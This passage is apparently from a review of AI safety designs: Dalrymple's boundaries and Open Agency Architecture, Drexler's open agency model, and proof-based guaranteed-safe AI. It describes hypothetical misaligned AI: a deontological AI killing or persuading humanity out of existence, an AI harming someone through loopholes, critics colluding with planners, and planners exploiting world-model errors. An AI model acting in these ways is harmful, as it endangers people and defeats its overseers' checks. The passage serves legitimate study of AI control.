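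Dalrymple was looking for a condition that would follow from everything people would endorse on full reflection, and that would itself imply that the AI doesn't kill everyone. He supposed that a short list of such prohibitions might be enough for survival, and he called this the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. People could then take their time over the rest of ethics.

An AI that protects boundaries should prevent violence and pandemics, because a murderer or a new virus comes from outside the body. But cancer grows inside the body, and an AI that went in to remove it would itself cross the boundary. Dalrymple accepted that his system probably wouldn't stop people dying of cancer.

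Even the virus example is unclear. A commenter under Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) noted that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in, much as it does nutrients. The commenter couldn't see how to distinguish the two without referring to the cell's preferences. Critch's decision rule offers a way, since a virus takes over the cell's decision-making and a nutrient sustains it, but this distinction depends on what happens after the crossing as well as on the crossing itself.

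In 2022 Dalrymple also described a "night watchman", a single AI powerful enough to stop anyone from attacking anyone else and designed to do little more. Its score would depend only on the worst-off citizen, the one whose boundaries had been violated most severely or who fell furthest short of a basic share of natural resources. The watchman therefore could not make up for one person's injury by making others happier. But once one citizen was at −10, the score would also stay the same if a thousand others fell from 0 to −10. Dalrymple acknowledged that if the watchman ever failed, there would be no way to recover.

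According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the think tank Forethought has since extended the idea to space by proposing to send a superintelligent night watchman with every probe that leaves the solar system. The watchman would enforce property rights and prevent astronomical suffering or the destruction of the universe. Clark lists some of the same dangers on a larger scale: the watchman would amount to an eternal government, and identical watchmen could all fail at once.

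### Seven test cases

Lakin proposed infiltration as a measure of "piercing" a boundary, and a reader asked whether seven particular actions would count. Dalrymple replied with a definition that compares the errors of two models. The first is an abstract model in which influence reaches a person only through the boundary. The second is the best model that has the same parts but lets influence cross anywhere. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the difference between their errors larger than it would otherwise have been.

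| Action | Does it pierce? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech arrives through the senses in the usual way |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | An AI needs separate goals to cover this |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help doesn't add to what would have happened anyway |
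| Encasing a house in concrete with someone inside | Probably | The model expects people to be able to walk to nearby streets |
| Giving someone free food they would have bought | Probably not | They can still refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade to someone who has just seen another person's advertisement | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency without corrupting it |
| Showing them the advertisement | Maybe | It depends whether the advertisement works like ordinary human influence |

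Dalrymple's gap for a person's next state and actions equals Critch's infiltration if errors are measured in bits and the first model is the best one that respects the boundary. The concrete walls affect the person inside only through skin and eyes, so infiltration could stay at zero. They still widen Dalrymple's gap because his model also describes what people can typically do. He added that more concrete around someone already imprisoned would make no further difference. The definition therefore protects people's usual condition, which may not be a good one.

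### Food, water and air

Dalrymple conceded that an AI could respect every boundary and still use up everything people live on, so he wanted to add a few positive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and Dalrymple, 2024), he agreed that this list should be small enough to manage.

The list has to cover everything people come to depend on, and that may grow. A commenter on Lakin's compilation imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until nobody remembers how to run it, and then switches off the machines. Everyone would then die, though the AI had crossed no boundary. Lakin replied that an AI that had promised to support people would be stealing from them by stopping. This answer works only if the AI made such a promise and the definition of a boundary covers promises. Dalrymple's minimum goals seem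 a better defence, because they would require that people keep getting food whether or not anyone had promised it.

### Persuasion

Dalrymple called advertising a weak point of the whole concept. A purely informational boundary lets an argument in through the eyes and ears, even if it is persuasive enough to ruin someone's life. Another critic of the approach found little comfort in limiting attackers to these ordinary channels.

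Dalrymple suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people. AI systems of roughly human ability would inspect each proposed action and reject any that they could read as a meaningful message. This rule reverses Karnofsky's arrangement, in which a tool could only display messages, and it would make a tool or an oracle useless. Dalrymple also suggested testing for deception by modelling what a person believes, though he noted that such models are not fully accurate and asked for more proposals.

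### Surgery and consent

Dalrymple argued that boundaries alone are not enough, because an overzealous protector would stop a surgeon from cutting through a patient's skin to remove a tumour, even if the patient had asked for the operation. People need "boundary protocols", procedures for opening a boundary to someone else. He thought Critch's full vision of such protocols would be strictly better than his own plan if it worked, but he couldn't see how to work out the mathematics.

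Critch had begun to define consent with an example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and that rule leads Bailey to open up, then Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. Consent here is a result of the other party's own decision-making. This definition is promising for the surgeon's case, but it relies on knowing that nobody has corrupted the decision, so the problem of persuasion remains. It also gives no obvious guidance about an unconscious accident victim, who can't decide anything.

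Some boundary violations seem right even without consent. The commenter who imagined the automated economy gave the example of killing Hitler in 1940. Lakin wondered whether the theory should then minimise the total number of violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. An AI that may violate one boundary to prevent several other violations needs a way to compare them, and that requires much of what a minimal ethic was supposed to leave out.

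### Where one boundary ends

Critch's examples of boundaries are most convincing for healthy adults. A reader of his post asked at what age a baby has full boundaries, how someone's boundaries fade as they slowly die, and what personal space means for two people locked in a closet. The reader thought people should choose boundaries to suit their situation and aims instead of treating them as given.

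Another reader, responding to the dialogue between Lakin and Dalrymple, asked whether euthanasia always violates a boundary, and how much of a toxin somebody may release near another person, given that everyone breathes out carbon dioxide. The reader saw an advantage in letting law and custom settle some of these cases, because an AI could then follow the boundaries that courts already protect. This is practical, but it gives up part of what attracted Critch to the idea. Property lines differ between countries, and an alien mind could not work them out from information theory, so his argument about agreement is much stronger for skin than for property lines.

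### Boundaries that move

Scott Garrabrant, who had worked on a related mathematical theory of agents, called Critch's post his favourite reading on Less Wrong in the past year, but disputed several details. He doubted that every feature of a boundary belongs on either the active or the passive side. In a handshake, for example, each hand's position depends on both people. Critch suggested splitting the boundary into very fine features and using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to decide which side controls each one more. Garrabrant agreed that this would produce a division, though not necessarily a natural one. He also disliked the model's use of a single clock for the whole world, and Dalrymple agreed that it was inadequate.

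Demski (2023) made the best-known technical objection in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, crediting it to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model has one variable for each small region of space and time, and a grasshopper that may hop left or right depending on what it senses. A blanket around both possible paths contains a lot of empty air, while a blanket around only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be leaves out part of the grasshopper. No fixed set of regions contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else. A variable that means "the grasshopper, wherever it is" would solve this, but defining it requires already having identified the grasshopper, which is what the blanket was supposed to do.

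John Wentworth, another researcher on the foundations of agency, replied that the variables needn't be regions of space. The temperature of the grasshopper's surface, for example, is a valid variable even though the surface moves. Demski accepted this and stopped endorsing the original argument. But in the discussion that followed, Demski pointed out that if the blanket can be any variable, it might lose the arrows of cause and effect that let Critch distinguish an input from an output. This leaves a narrower problem for Critch, whose definition needs both moving boundaries and a direction of influence.

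Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), found a related confusion in neuroscience, where Karl Friston's followers use Markov blankets to say where an organism ends. They distinguished using a Markov blanket to reason about a model from treating it as a physical boundary. A set of variables can separate two parts of a model without corresponding to any boundary in nature.

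The choice of $\phi$ raises the same worry. One researcher considered how to apply Critch's formula to Lenia, a simulated world in which patterns called gliders move while holding their shape. A glider in an empty world does nothing surprising, so many arbitrary ways of dividing up the world show low infiltration. Adding bullets for the glider to dodge removes most of these accidental boundaries, but someone has to decide which bullets to include. The researcher concluded that it would be better to start from the world's causal mechanisms and find boundaries by intervening, as a person prods an insect to see whether it is alive.

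### Looking for boundaries in data

An AI must be able to find people's boundaries in order to respect them. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) describes a program that searches for agents in unlabelled data.

1. Discard variables that hardly change.
2. Group the remaining variables by how much information they share.
3. Test whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak $\varepsilon$.
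4. If the test fails, try again with fewer groups.
5. Sort each group's variables into inputs, outputs and interior, and assign the rest to the environment.

Zarncke tested the program on a simulation of several simple controllers in a shared environment. When the controllers shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program quickly merged them into one agent. It also merged separate things that behave identically, such as solar panels responding to the same sunlight. It needed many samples and misclassified variables that rarely changed. Zarncke says it can't yet find agents in real data.

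This merging is a serious problem for a safety specification. People share food, talk and raise children together, so a strict test might treat a family as one living system. Harm that one member did to another would then happen inside the boundary. A looser test would treat the family members as separate systems, but would also tolerate larger leaks. Zarncke proposes choosing the amount of leakage that allows the best predictions, which may not be the amount that best protects people.

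*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) treats a Markov blanket as a matter of degree rather than as either present or absent. It assigns each point in space a number between 0 and 1 for how completely the local blanket separates inside from outside. A graded measure suits a baby or a dying person better than a yes-or-no test, but a rule that forbids violations would still need a threshold.

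### An AI that wants to hurt Steve

Thomas Cederborg argued that even a perfectly enforced boundary may not protect someone from a clever enemy. Suppose an AI is trying to hurt a man named Steve without affecting anything inside his boundary. It can create minds that Steve would care about, make them suffer and never tell him. It needn't read Steve's thoughts, because someone who knew him earlier could tell it what he cares about.

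Designers could patch that hole, but Cederborg thought patching would never be enough, since a cleverer AI will find holes that no human can. The boundary would have to keep the AI from wanting to hurt Steve at all. Cederborg was especially worried about an AI that takes its goals from humanity as a whole, because a small group of fanatics who think heretics deserve torture might determine what it wants. Steve's boundary should therefore cover the choice of which preferences *about Steve* the AI adopts. It can't cover everything Steve cares about, since two people may want opposite things done with the same monument.

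This repeats Omohundro's argument against constraints and, like his, applies mainly to an AI that is already hostile. Cederborg accepted that boundaries might be useful against other dangers. Dalrymple wanted to keep powerful systems contained and take from them only plans for bounded tasks, after checking that the plans respected people's boundaries. He did not plan to release a hostile agent and rely on the boundary to restrain it. Even a planner that bears Steve no ill will may harm him, though, if the list of minimum goals omits his water supply and the easiest plan disrupts it.

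Another commenter on Lakin's 2024 post suspected that no definition of a boundary could succeed. If the boundary is narrow, there will be easy ways to torture someone without piercing it, and if it includes everything that matters to a person, people's boundaries will overlap and everyone will constantly pierce everyone else's. Another participant replied, fairly, that nobody had shown this for every possible definition. But the existing definitions do face this dilemma, and Dalrymple dealt with it by keeping the boundary narrow and listing the other necessities separately.

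### Whether an AI that follows rules is safe

Boundaries belong to deontology, a family of moral theories that judge acts by duties and prohibitions more than by results. D'Alessandro (2024) argued in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI guided by such a theory would not necessarily be safe. Many deontologists hold that harming someone is much worse than failing to benefit them. On that view, because everyone who is born will suffer some harm, creating a person is wrong if the good in a typical life doesn't greatly outweigh the bad. A sufficiently capable AI that believed this might prefer that humanity die out.

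It might do more than decline to help. D'Alessandro imagined an AI that expects people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, and that tries to minimise its own future wrongs. To this AI, painlessly killing about ten billion people would seem clearly better than helping to create $10^{23}$ or more. An AI with stricter scruples would not kill anyone, but it might persuade humanity's leaders that people should stop having children.

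Adding an absolute ban on harm doesn't solve the problem. Almost any act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that must avoid every such chance could do almost nothing. Designers could permit acts whose chance of harm is below some threshold, but the threshold would be arbitrary. If the AI had to choose between two forbidden acts, the threshold also wouldn't help it choose, even if one act would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone.

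Libertarian deontology, which starts from the idea that people own themselves, is the closest theory to boundaries that D'Alessandro considered. He thought it might avoid some of the problems, because creating a child doesn't obviously *use* the child in a forbidden way. But it struggles to forbid buying up all of a scarce necessity, or building a deadly virus in a garage before it is released.

His argument applies more strongly to one of the two ways Dalrymple hoped to use boundaries. A night watchman that scores the whole world would aim to reduce the number of violations, and a world with no citizens would have no boundaries to violate. A check that only accepts or rejects plans would not aim to reduce that number, so it would not favour having fewer people. Killing or sterilising people would count as a violation, but persuading them to have no children might not, because Dalrymple's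 definition permits ordinary argument.

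## Two open agency designs

A system that accepts or rejects plans also needs some way to write them, predict their effects and carry out the ones that pass. Dalrymple in December 2022 and Drexler in February 2023 each published a design for the whole system, and both used the phrase "open agency". An agency here is an organisation with different jobs in it, like a space agency. Dalrymple's post came out first, but *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, reports that he took the name and many of the broad ideas from Drexler.

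Both designs separate planning from acting. Drexler's relies for safety on competition between AI systems and on people's choices, while Dalrymple's relies on mathematical proof.

### Drexler's division of roles

Drexler started from the way language models work. Given a prompt and a random number, a model produces one of many possible outputs, and users throw most of them away. He thought this made such models natural planners, because a client can ask for twenty plans and discard nineteen. He had in mind large projects such as building a factory, setting up a communication system or developing a drug. A factory might go like this:

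1. People write a prompt with the goal, the budget and the deadline, and several generative models each propose plans.
2. Other models compare the plans and look for faults in them.
3. People choose a plan with the help of these criticisms.
4. Separate agents do bounded pieces of the work, such as ordering steel or laying out the wiring, each with its own budget and schedule.
5. Monitoring systems report on spending and results, and people revise the plan.

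Booking a trip can follow the same pattern. One system suggests itineraries, the traveller picks one, and another system makes the reservations. Drexler said that people often use AI this way already, and argued that the pattern would also work for much more capable systems. He contrasted it with the older picture of a single powerful agent.

| | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Internal to the agent, and by default they include seeking power | People supply them as prompts |
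| Plans | The agent makes them internally, perhaps in a form nobody can read | Several models write them out, and independent critics compare them |
| Actions | The agent acts, perhaps against opposition | Many task agents each take small steps |
| Control | People face a powerful and possibly deceptive system | Independent monitors report, and people revise the plan |

Omohundro's chess robot resists anyone who tries to change its goal, but a planning model that gets a new prompt writes a different plan. The planner also has to write its plan in a form that other components can carry out, so reviewers can inspect it and reject it if it is badly explained. Drexler acknowledged that a description clear enough for software might not always be clear to people.

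Ngo had objected in 2019 that weak services would be hard to combine and strong ones hard to make safe. Drexler's 2023 open agency design uses strong ones. He described an open agency as a set of roles and wrote that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A very large, highly capable model could fill any or all of the roles. The designers limit the job, including what the model has to produce, what resources it can use and whether its output takes effect without further review. This removes much of the competitive disadvantage, since the designers don't have to make the planner less capable. It also makes the design depend more on Drexler's argument that capable systems need not collude, because a model that fills five roles can bring the same hidden flaw to all five.

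He did not want an agency for tasks such as driving a car or playing a board game, which call for fast decisions by one system. He thought a single agent could do them efficiently and without much danger. He also did not think the design would protect the world from agents that other people build. Protection would require further systems that together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, and perhaps a degree of human coordination that is hard to get.

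### How much a choice among plans can do

One commenter under *The Open Agency Model* calculated that people add little information by choosing among plans. Picking one plan from $N$ supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten plans and 32 bits, or four bytes, for four billion. A plan for an advanced task contains kilobytes, so nearly everything in it comes from the model that wrote it. The commenter suggested that people instead repeatedly compare two proposals and tell the model which is better. Comparing four billion proposals in pairs would give two billion bits.

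The calculation is right, and it weakens the case for relying on selection alone to put human values into a plan. It matters less if the goal is only to avoid a disaster, since rejecting a plan takes a single bit. But rejection helps only if some other proposal lacks the flaw, and if every planner has learned the same mistake, twenty proposals are no better than one. Giving planners feedback also brings back the problem of advice chosen for its effect on the reader, because a planner that learns from reviewers' approval gets better at winning it.

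Another commenter thought Drexler had made single agents look worse than they need to be. Designers can also give a single agent a budget and a deadline, and require it to write out its plans. Organisations with many parts can be stubborn about their goals too, as corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies are, and a company of decent people can still drift into doing harm. The complaint is fair to make about the table, which compares a bad agent with a well-run agency. Separate roles still have an advantage, because people can replace a planner or add a critic without rebuilding the rest. But how easily the whole system changes course depends on details that Drexler's short article doesn't give.

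The commenter who had counted the bits also asked how an open agency would decide what to tell customers, or which promises a political party should make. Schedules and budgets limit the size of a sales campaign but not what it tells people, so somebody would have to write a separate constraint for that.

### Drexler's restatement

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) argued that aligning a superintelligent entity is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. In his view, it is unnecessary because people can use the same intelligence in an agency rather than an entity, and insufficient because careless or malicious owners could still build something harmful, so the world needs defences anyway. He also described the competition between components more explicitly than before. Planners compete to write the best proposals and critiques, and advisers compete to find problems. People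 choose between the plans, and the agents that do the work compete on reliability and cost.

He also proposed using untrusted systems for safety work. In a simulated war game, for example, some systems would look for ways to seize power and others for ways to stop them. He still called progress in alignment extraordinarily important, partly because better-aligned systems are more useful. But he objected to people arguing for restrictions on AI on the premise that nobody can use it safely without a breakthrough in alignment.

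*Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026), which Drexler prepared with help from Claude, summarises 27 articles. Its central claim is that intelligence is a resource and not a creature. Human organisations send spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understands the whole project, and Drexler thinks superintelligent AI systems could fill every role in such an organisation. He grants that a system with unbounded goals would tend to gather resources and protect itself, but he thinks people can build highly capable AI without giving it such goals. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he wrote that today's systems show "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a prompt or a role.

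The spacecraft example is good evidence that an organisation can do what none of its members can. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the members of a space agency are roughly equal in ability and work at a speed their managers can follow. Drexler is partly right to take the spread of "agentic" products as a sign that development is moving in the direction he proposes, since they organise work around tasks. A coding agent does work on an assigned task, but it usually plans the work and runs the commands itself, which merges two roles that Drexler wants to keep apart. An automatically generated summary of *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists when people might still want agents among the questions he has left underexplored.

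### Dalrymple's limited aim

Dalrymple (2022), in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposed a system whose purpose was to help end the "acute risk period", the time in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI and nobody could reliably stop it. The system had to do this ethically and without creating catastrophic risks worse than those people already faced. He would have preferred an AI that people could trust as they trust a virtuous person, but he feared that nobody would know how to make one before AGI arrived. He therefore designed the system as a stopgap, which its founders might run for a fixed number of decades while others worked on that harder problem.

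The aim is modest only in the values it requires. Dalrymple expected the system to build planetary-scale infrastructure. Kolly and Segerie mention nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot as methods the people in charge might consider.

At the top level the design separates three activities: learning about the world and about what people want, planning, and acting in real time. Dalrymple's precedent was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans its moves inside that model. He thought it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, so separating the parts needn't cost performance. The architecture has roughly these stages:

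1. AI modellers write a formal description of how the world works, and human experts review the changes much as programmers review code. A record shows who has approved each part, who defers to whom and where they agree to disagree. Some AI systems look for events that the model allows but that would greatly surprise people, since these may reveal mistakes.
2. AI "elicitors" help people express, in the model's formal language, what must not happen and what they want the system to achieve. Some of them search for outcomes that meet every stated requirement and that people would still hate.
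3. A reinforcement learning program trains policies inside the model. A simulator searches for ways in which each policy could go wrong and trains it on those cases.
4. A model-checker tries to prove a limit on how badly a policy can do by each requirement. A bargaining program then selects a policy that balances the interests of the people represented.
5. Those people receive reports on what the policy would do and on what would happen without it, and decide by some form of vote whether to release it. They can also examine it with ordinary safety methods, such as having testers attack it.
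6. The released policy works at a high level and hands detailed tasks to narrower policies with short time limits. Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for the high-level policy and a minute for a narrow one. After the deadline the reward turns negative, so a policy scores best by shutting down on time.

### Understanding the model without understanding the policy

Yudkowsky had complained that people can't check a plan that is much cleverer than they are. Dalrymple answered that they need to understand the world in which the plan operates, but can rely on a proof to check the plan itself. Go shows why this might work, because its rules fit on a page even though no human fully understands how the best programs play. Dalrymple would discard anything the AI has learned about the world that people can't understand, but would keep its policy even if nobody can understand it.

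A proof about a neural network covers all of it, including the parts that people can't interpret by reading it. One way to produce such a proof is branch and bound. The checker divides all the situations the policy might encounter into groups and computes an upper limit on the chance of harm in each. If the limit is low enough, the group passes. Otherwise, the checker splits the group into smaller ones and tries again. AI systems can suggest where to split. A bad or malicious suggestion wastes computing time, but it cannot make an unsafe group pass. So people can use AI systems they don't trust for most of the work, provided that they trust the much simpler program that checks the finished proof.

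In 2023, it was uncertain whether this was practical. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, but model-checking for systems trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments. Dalrymple explicitly assumed that the methods would improve soon enough for a coalition to adopt his plan, and that developers could train a policy to stop at a deadline without locking in its effects.

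### The two sufficiency hypotheses

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that people can train a purely predictive world model that is accurate enough, about enough of the world, to end the acute risk period. It also holds that a group of people can understand this model as well as people understand existing science.

Kolly and Segerie thought the model would need to cover only quantum chemistry and everything above it, because the check should stop an AI that was likely to interfere with a particle physics experiment even if nobody had a complete theory of physics. The model would still have to switch between levels of detail. It must include the reactions that could cause an explosion when a robot is running a chemistry experiment, but can be much coarser when the same robot is sweeping the floor. Dalrymple agreed that this would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects,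 but thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which the previous section introduced as the hope that a short list of prohibitions is enough for survival, concerns the specification. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, a complete course of events over a limited time. The hypothesis is that people can find understandable features $f_1, \dots, f_n$, each with a value of zero or less, for which

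$$f_1(\tau) \approx 0,\ \dots,\ f_n(\tau) \approx 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{humanity very probably survives}$$

It also requires that some policy using scientifically accessible technology can keep all the features near zero with high probability. While the system is first building its infrastructure, Dalrymple would count only the difference its own actions make.

His everyday example was hearing. We can know that a listener's ears are safe below 80 decibels without having a theory of music. If $L$ is the peak volume of a concert in decibels, a suitable feature is $f = \min(0,\ 80 - L)$. A concert that peaks at 75 decibels scores 0 and one that peaks at 95 scores −15. Complete silence also scores 0, because the feature covers only one harm and doesn't measure how good the concert is. Dalrymple's main candidates for the features of a whole world were boundaries.

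### Credal sets

A proof about a model is worth little if the model is wrong, and Dalrymple once criticised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's plans for provably beneficial AI for this reason. Dalrymple later came to think that good enough models were possible, but probably only if they used credal sets. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions that people use when a single distribution would imply too much certainty. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

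Suppose a policy runs a chemical plant and the specification allows at most a 5% chance of an explosion. A contaminated batch always explodes if the plant uses it. Experts cannot agree on how often batches are contaminated, except that the chance is somewhere between 2% and 10%. An ordinary model would settle on one figure, say 4%. A credal set keeps the whole range, and the policy has to pass at every point in it. With $C$ for the set and $\pi$ for the policy, the condition is

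$$\max_{P \in C} P(\text{explosion} \mid \pi) \le 0.05$$

| Policy | Risk with the single estimate | Worst risk in the credal set |
|---|---|---|
| Use the batch untested | 4%, so it passes | 10%, so it fails |
| Test it first, with a test that catches nine contaminated batches in ten | 0.4%, so it passes | 1%, so it passes |

With the single estimate, a policy passes that may be twice as dangerous as the rule allows. Considering only the worst possible outcome would be too strict, because neither policy would pass when the batch might be contaminated and the test might miss it. The credal set falls between the two, using the worst case for what experts can't quantify and averages for what they can.

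A commenter under Dalrymple's post, who had discussed the plan with him, thought it relied heavily on this middle ground. The set has to be wide enough that, for any harmful policy, some model in it exposes the harm. It must also be narrow enough that a useful policy can pass without guarding against every wildly unlikely movement of molecules. If the experts widen the range to between 2% and 60%, the tested batch has a worst-case risk of 6% and no policy passes. If they keep the original range and the true rate is 60%, the checker certifies a risk of 1% when the actual risk is 6%.

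This counts against Dalrymple's claim that if any of his hypotheses failed, people would notice before deployment, so the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". People would notice if the checker couldn't find a proof, but a missing hazard doesn't stop the proof from succeeding. The systems that search for surprising events might find the hazard in time, but this isn't guaranteed.

The mathematics also limits who can review the model. Dalrymple favoured infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's version of the theory. According to Kolly and Segerie, Kosoy said that only three people in the world fully understood it. Experts in biology or economics would need software that hides most of the mathematics, and they would have to trust that software.

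### How the designs differ

The five questions from the start of the report bring out how little the two designs share beyond their name.

| Question | Drexler's open agency model | Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| What does the searching? | Several competing generative models | A reinforcement learning program inside a formal world model |
| What acts? | Many agents with bounded tasks | One high-level policy and its short-lived helpers |
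| What do the designers bound? | The task, budget and schedule of each role | The policy's possible effects, by proof, and its running time |
| Who or what checks? | Rival critics, monitors and people | A model-checker, then the people represented |
| What must people still trust? | That the critics don't collude with the planners, and that people choose well | The world model, the specification and the proof-checker |

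Dalrymple's high-level policy is an agent in the ordinary sense, because it chooses actions for their expected effect and carries them out. Kolly and Segerie describe it as able to function almost like an AGI. Dalrymple wants to prove things about this agent before anyone switches it on, whereas Drexler wants no agent at the top. In Drexler's model, people repeatedly choose among plans during a project, while in Dalrymple's they do most of their work before the agent is released.

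### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued in July 2022 against dividing AI into services. He addressed his argument to an imaginary Drexler and apologized for any misrepresentation. He expected that either the services would lack what makes intelligence powerful and wouldn't matter, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem. He also expected undivided systems to improve so fast that they would end the world before people with divided ones could save it. In his view, Drexler was avoiding the central problem.

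The dilemma is close to Ngo's, but Soares is worried about a specific danger. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour won't. A component that looks safe in its role today could then become unsafe, however the components are organised.

In the discussion of Dalrymple's post, Drexler replied that his argument about collusion doesn't assume any limit on intelligence. So he accepts that a component may be fully general but denies that anyone has to align it perfectly. This answers the objection if the critics remain independent and competent after the sudden change that Soares predicts. But if the change affects a whole family of models at once, including both planners and critics, the critics may fail just when people need them.

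Dalrymple also accepted that one component, the planner, would contain something like AGI. In his design, formal specifications and model-checking keep the planner directed at the intended goal. He didn't mind being accused of avoiding the central problem, if that problem is to build a system that humanity could happily defer to forever. He called his plan a compromise, adopted because time was short and theory had not progressed far enough.

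### Where the capability comes from

A commenter answered that this made the central problem sound grander than it is. In the commenter's view, the difficulty is to build a system that gains whatever understanding people lack for some impressive task, without killing them. The commenter guessed that AI systems would gain this understanding while building the world model, and warned that Dalrymple's plan, like others of its kind, risked "playing shell games with the generator of large effects on the world". That is, whichever component a critic asks about, its designer can say that the dangerous thinking happens in another.

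Dalrymple said that the planner would do the inventing, while the modellers would mostly organise science that people already have. He argued that large effects come from engineering, which needs ingenuity much faster than a human's but not necessarily new laws of nature. The planner gets its information about the world only from the formal model, so anything it invents rests on facts that people have reviewed.

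That answers the question of where, but it leaves two difficulties. A powerful planner searches for policies that score well in the model, including those that do so only because the model is wrong. The commenter who had discussed credal sets with Dalrymple described this as adversarial pressure on the theorem, and added that finding such a policy is essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI. The pessimistic simulator protects only against errors within the credal set.

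The other difficulty is that no proof covers the modellers, which Kolly and Segerie describe as language models near the level of AGI. If one of them slips a subtle falsehood into the world model's chemistry, only a reviewer or another AI system can catch it. Dalrymple is better placed here than the designer of an oracle, because his reviewers see small changes to a permanent document and can take months over each. Even so, his design replaces some of the trust in the planner with trust in the people and programs that describe its world.

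### Judging a formal specification

A commenter on Dalrymple's post asked why anyone should want a formal specification. The commenter argued that people don't have one in their heads, so they would have to judge a proposed one informally, which they do badly even when it is only a few hundred lines long. The commenter suggested that it might be simpler to let people judge the plans directly.

Dalrymple answered that informal judgement is inconsistent between people, and within one person when the same situation is worded differently. He wanted a property that limits some of the worst outcomes and guarantees a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to live at least as well as before. He cited laws as a precedent, because increasingly precise rules about what is forbidden seem to have reduced harm over the centuries. On readability, he hoped the right concepts would turn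 out to be surprisingly compact. He also pointed to Google, where he said at least three people had reviewed each of several billion lines of code. He thought AI assistants could help with the reading, but warned that their explanations were often untrue and could not replace understanding.

The examples give more reason to think that a large specification can be written than that it can be made right in advance. A specification for Dalrymple's policy has to be good enough on the day of release. Google runs its code every day and repairs what breaks. Courts and parliaments keep adjusting laws, and most citizens don't search for loopholes at superhuman speed.

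His design already includes a better answer, which is to have elicitors look for terrible outcomes that the specification allows and describe them to reviewers. People are much better at recognising a terrible outcome from a description than at finding the fault in a formula. If an elicitor describes a world in which everyone is alive, uninjured and locked indoors, the reviewers will know that a requirement is missing. But they still depend on the elicitors to find the bad outcomes before the planner does.

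### The cost, and the missing prototypes

Kolly and Segerie liked the plan and also called it crazy. Training this way would be slow and expensive, and the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for a year or more. The plan needs AI that is close to AGI to write the world model, which leaves little time before somebody builds AGI. Nobody has settled whether the participants in the bargaining would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, or how much weight each would get.

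*Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (Turan, Collins and colleagues, 2023), which Dalrymple co-wrote, proposed starting much smaller, with tools for decisions such as how a town divides its budget. In the budget example, the options are all the ways of dividing a fixed sum among a list of projects. Experts predict the results, and residents say what they care about. A program then looks for a fair compromise using Nash bargaining, a method from game theory that selects the option with the largest product of the participants' gains over a fallback.

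Suppose two residents value three budgets at (9, 1), (6, 5) and (2, 8), with the first resident's value first in each pair. Turan and colleagues suggest a fallback in which a randomly chosen participant dictates the result. In this example, the fallback gives an even chance of (9, 1) or (2, 8), worth an average of 5.5 to the first resident and 4.5 to the second. Only the middle budget leaves both residents better off than the fallback, with gains of 0.5 each and a product of 0.25, so the program selects it. This seems reasonable for a town budget, but in a system meant to reshape the world, whoever sets the fallback and the list of participants has already decided much of the result.

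Sceptics wanted to see the central idea working on something small. One later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's article doubted that anyone could build and run even a robot factory with a proof of its safety, a task the reviewer considered about the least an AI would have to do to be useful. The reviewer also found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to make as the Large Hadron Collider. About two years after the article, a much more sympathetic reviewer complained that a planned demonstration in a version of the video game *Super Mario* had never appeared, and gave the complete lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such designs more widely to policymakers. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy for half a year couldn't work out what the demonstration was meant to be, and reported that Kosoy couldn't either.

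In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the draft that it was largely outdated and that he no longer used "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name. He still counted its funded successor, Safeguarded AI, as an open agency architecture.

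## Guaranteed-safe AI: a world model, a specification and a verifier

Like Dalrymple, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro wanted a mathematical proof of safety before anyone switched on a powerful AI. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed that computers, laboratories and weapons be built to do nothing dangerous without a proof of safety that a machine could check. Omohundro, who devised the chess-robot argument, had warned in 2008 that there were a million ways to get around constraints. By 2023 he thought that constraints based on mathematical proof would hold against any machine, because no amount of intelligence lets a system prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

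### Checking a proof and finding one

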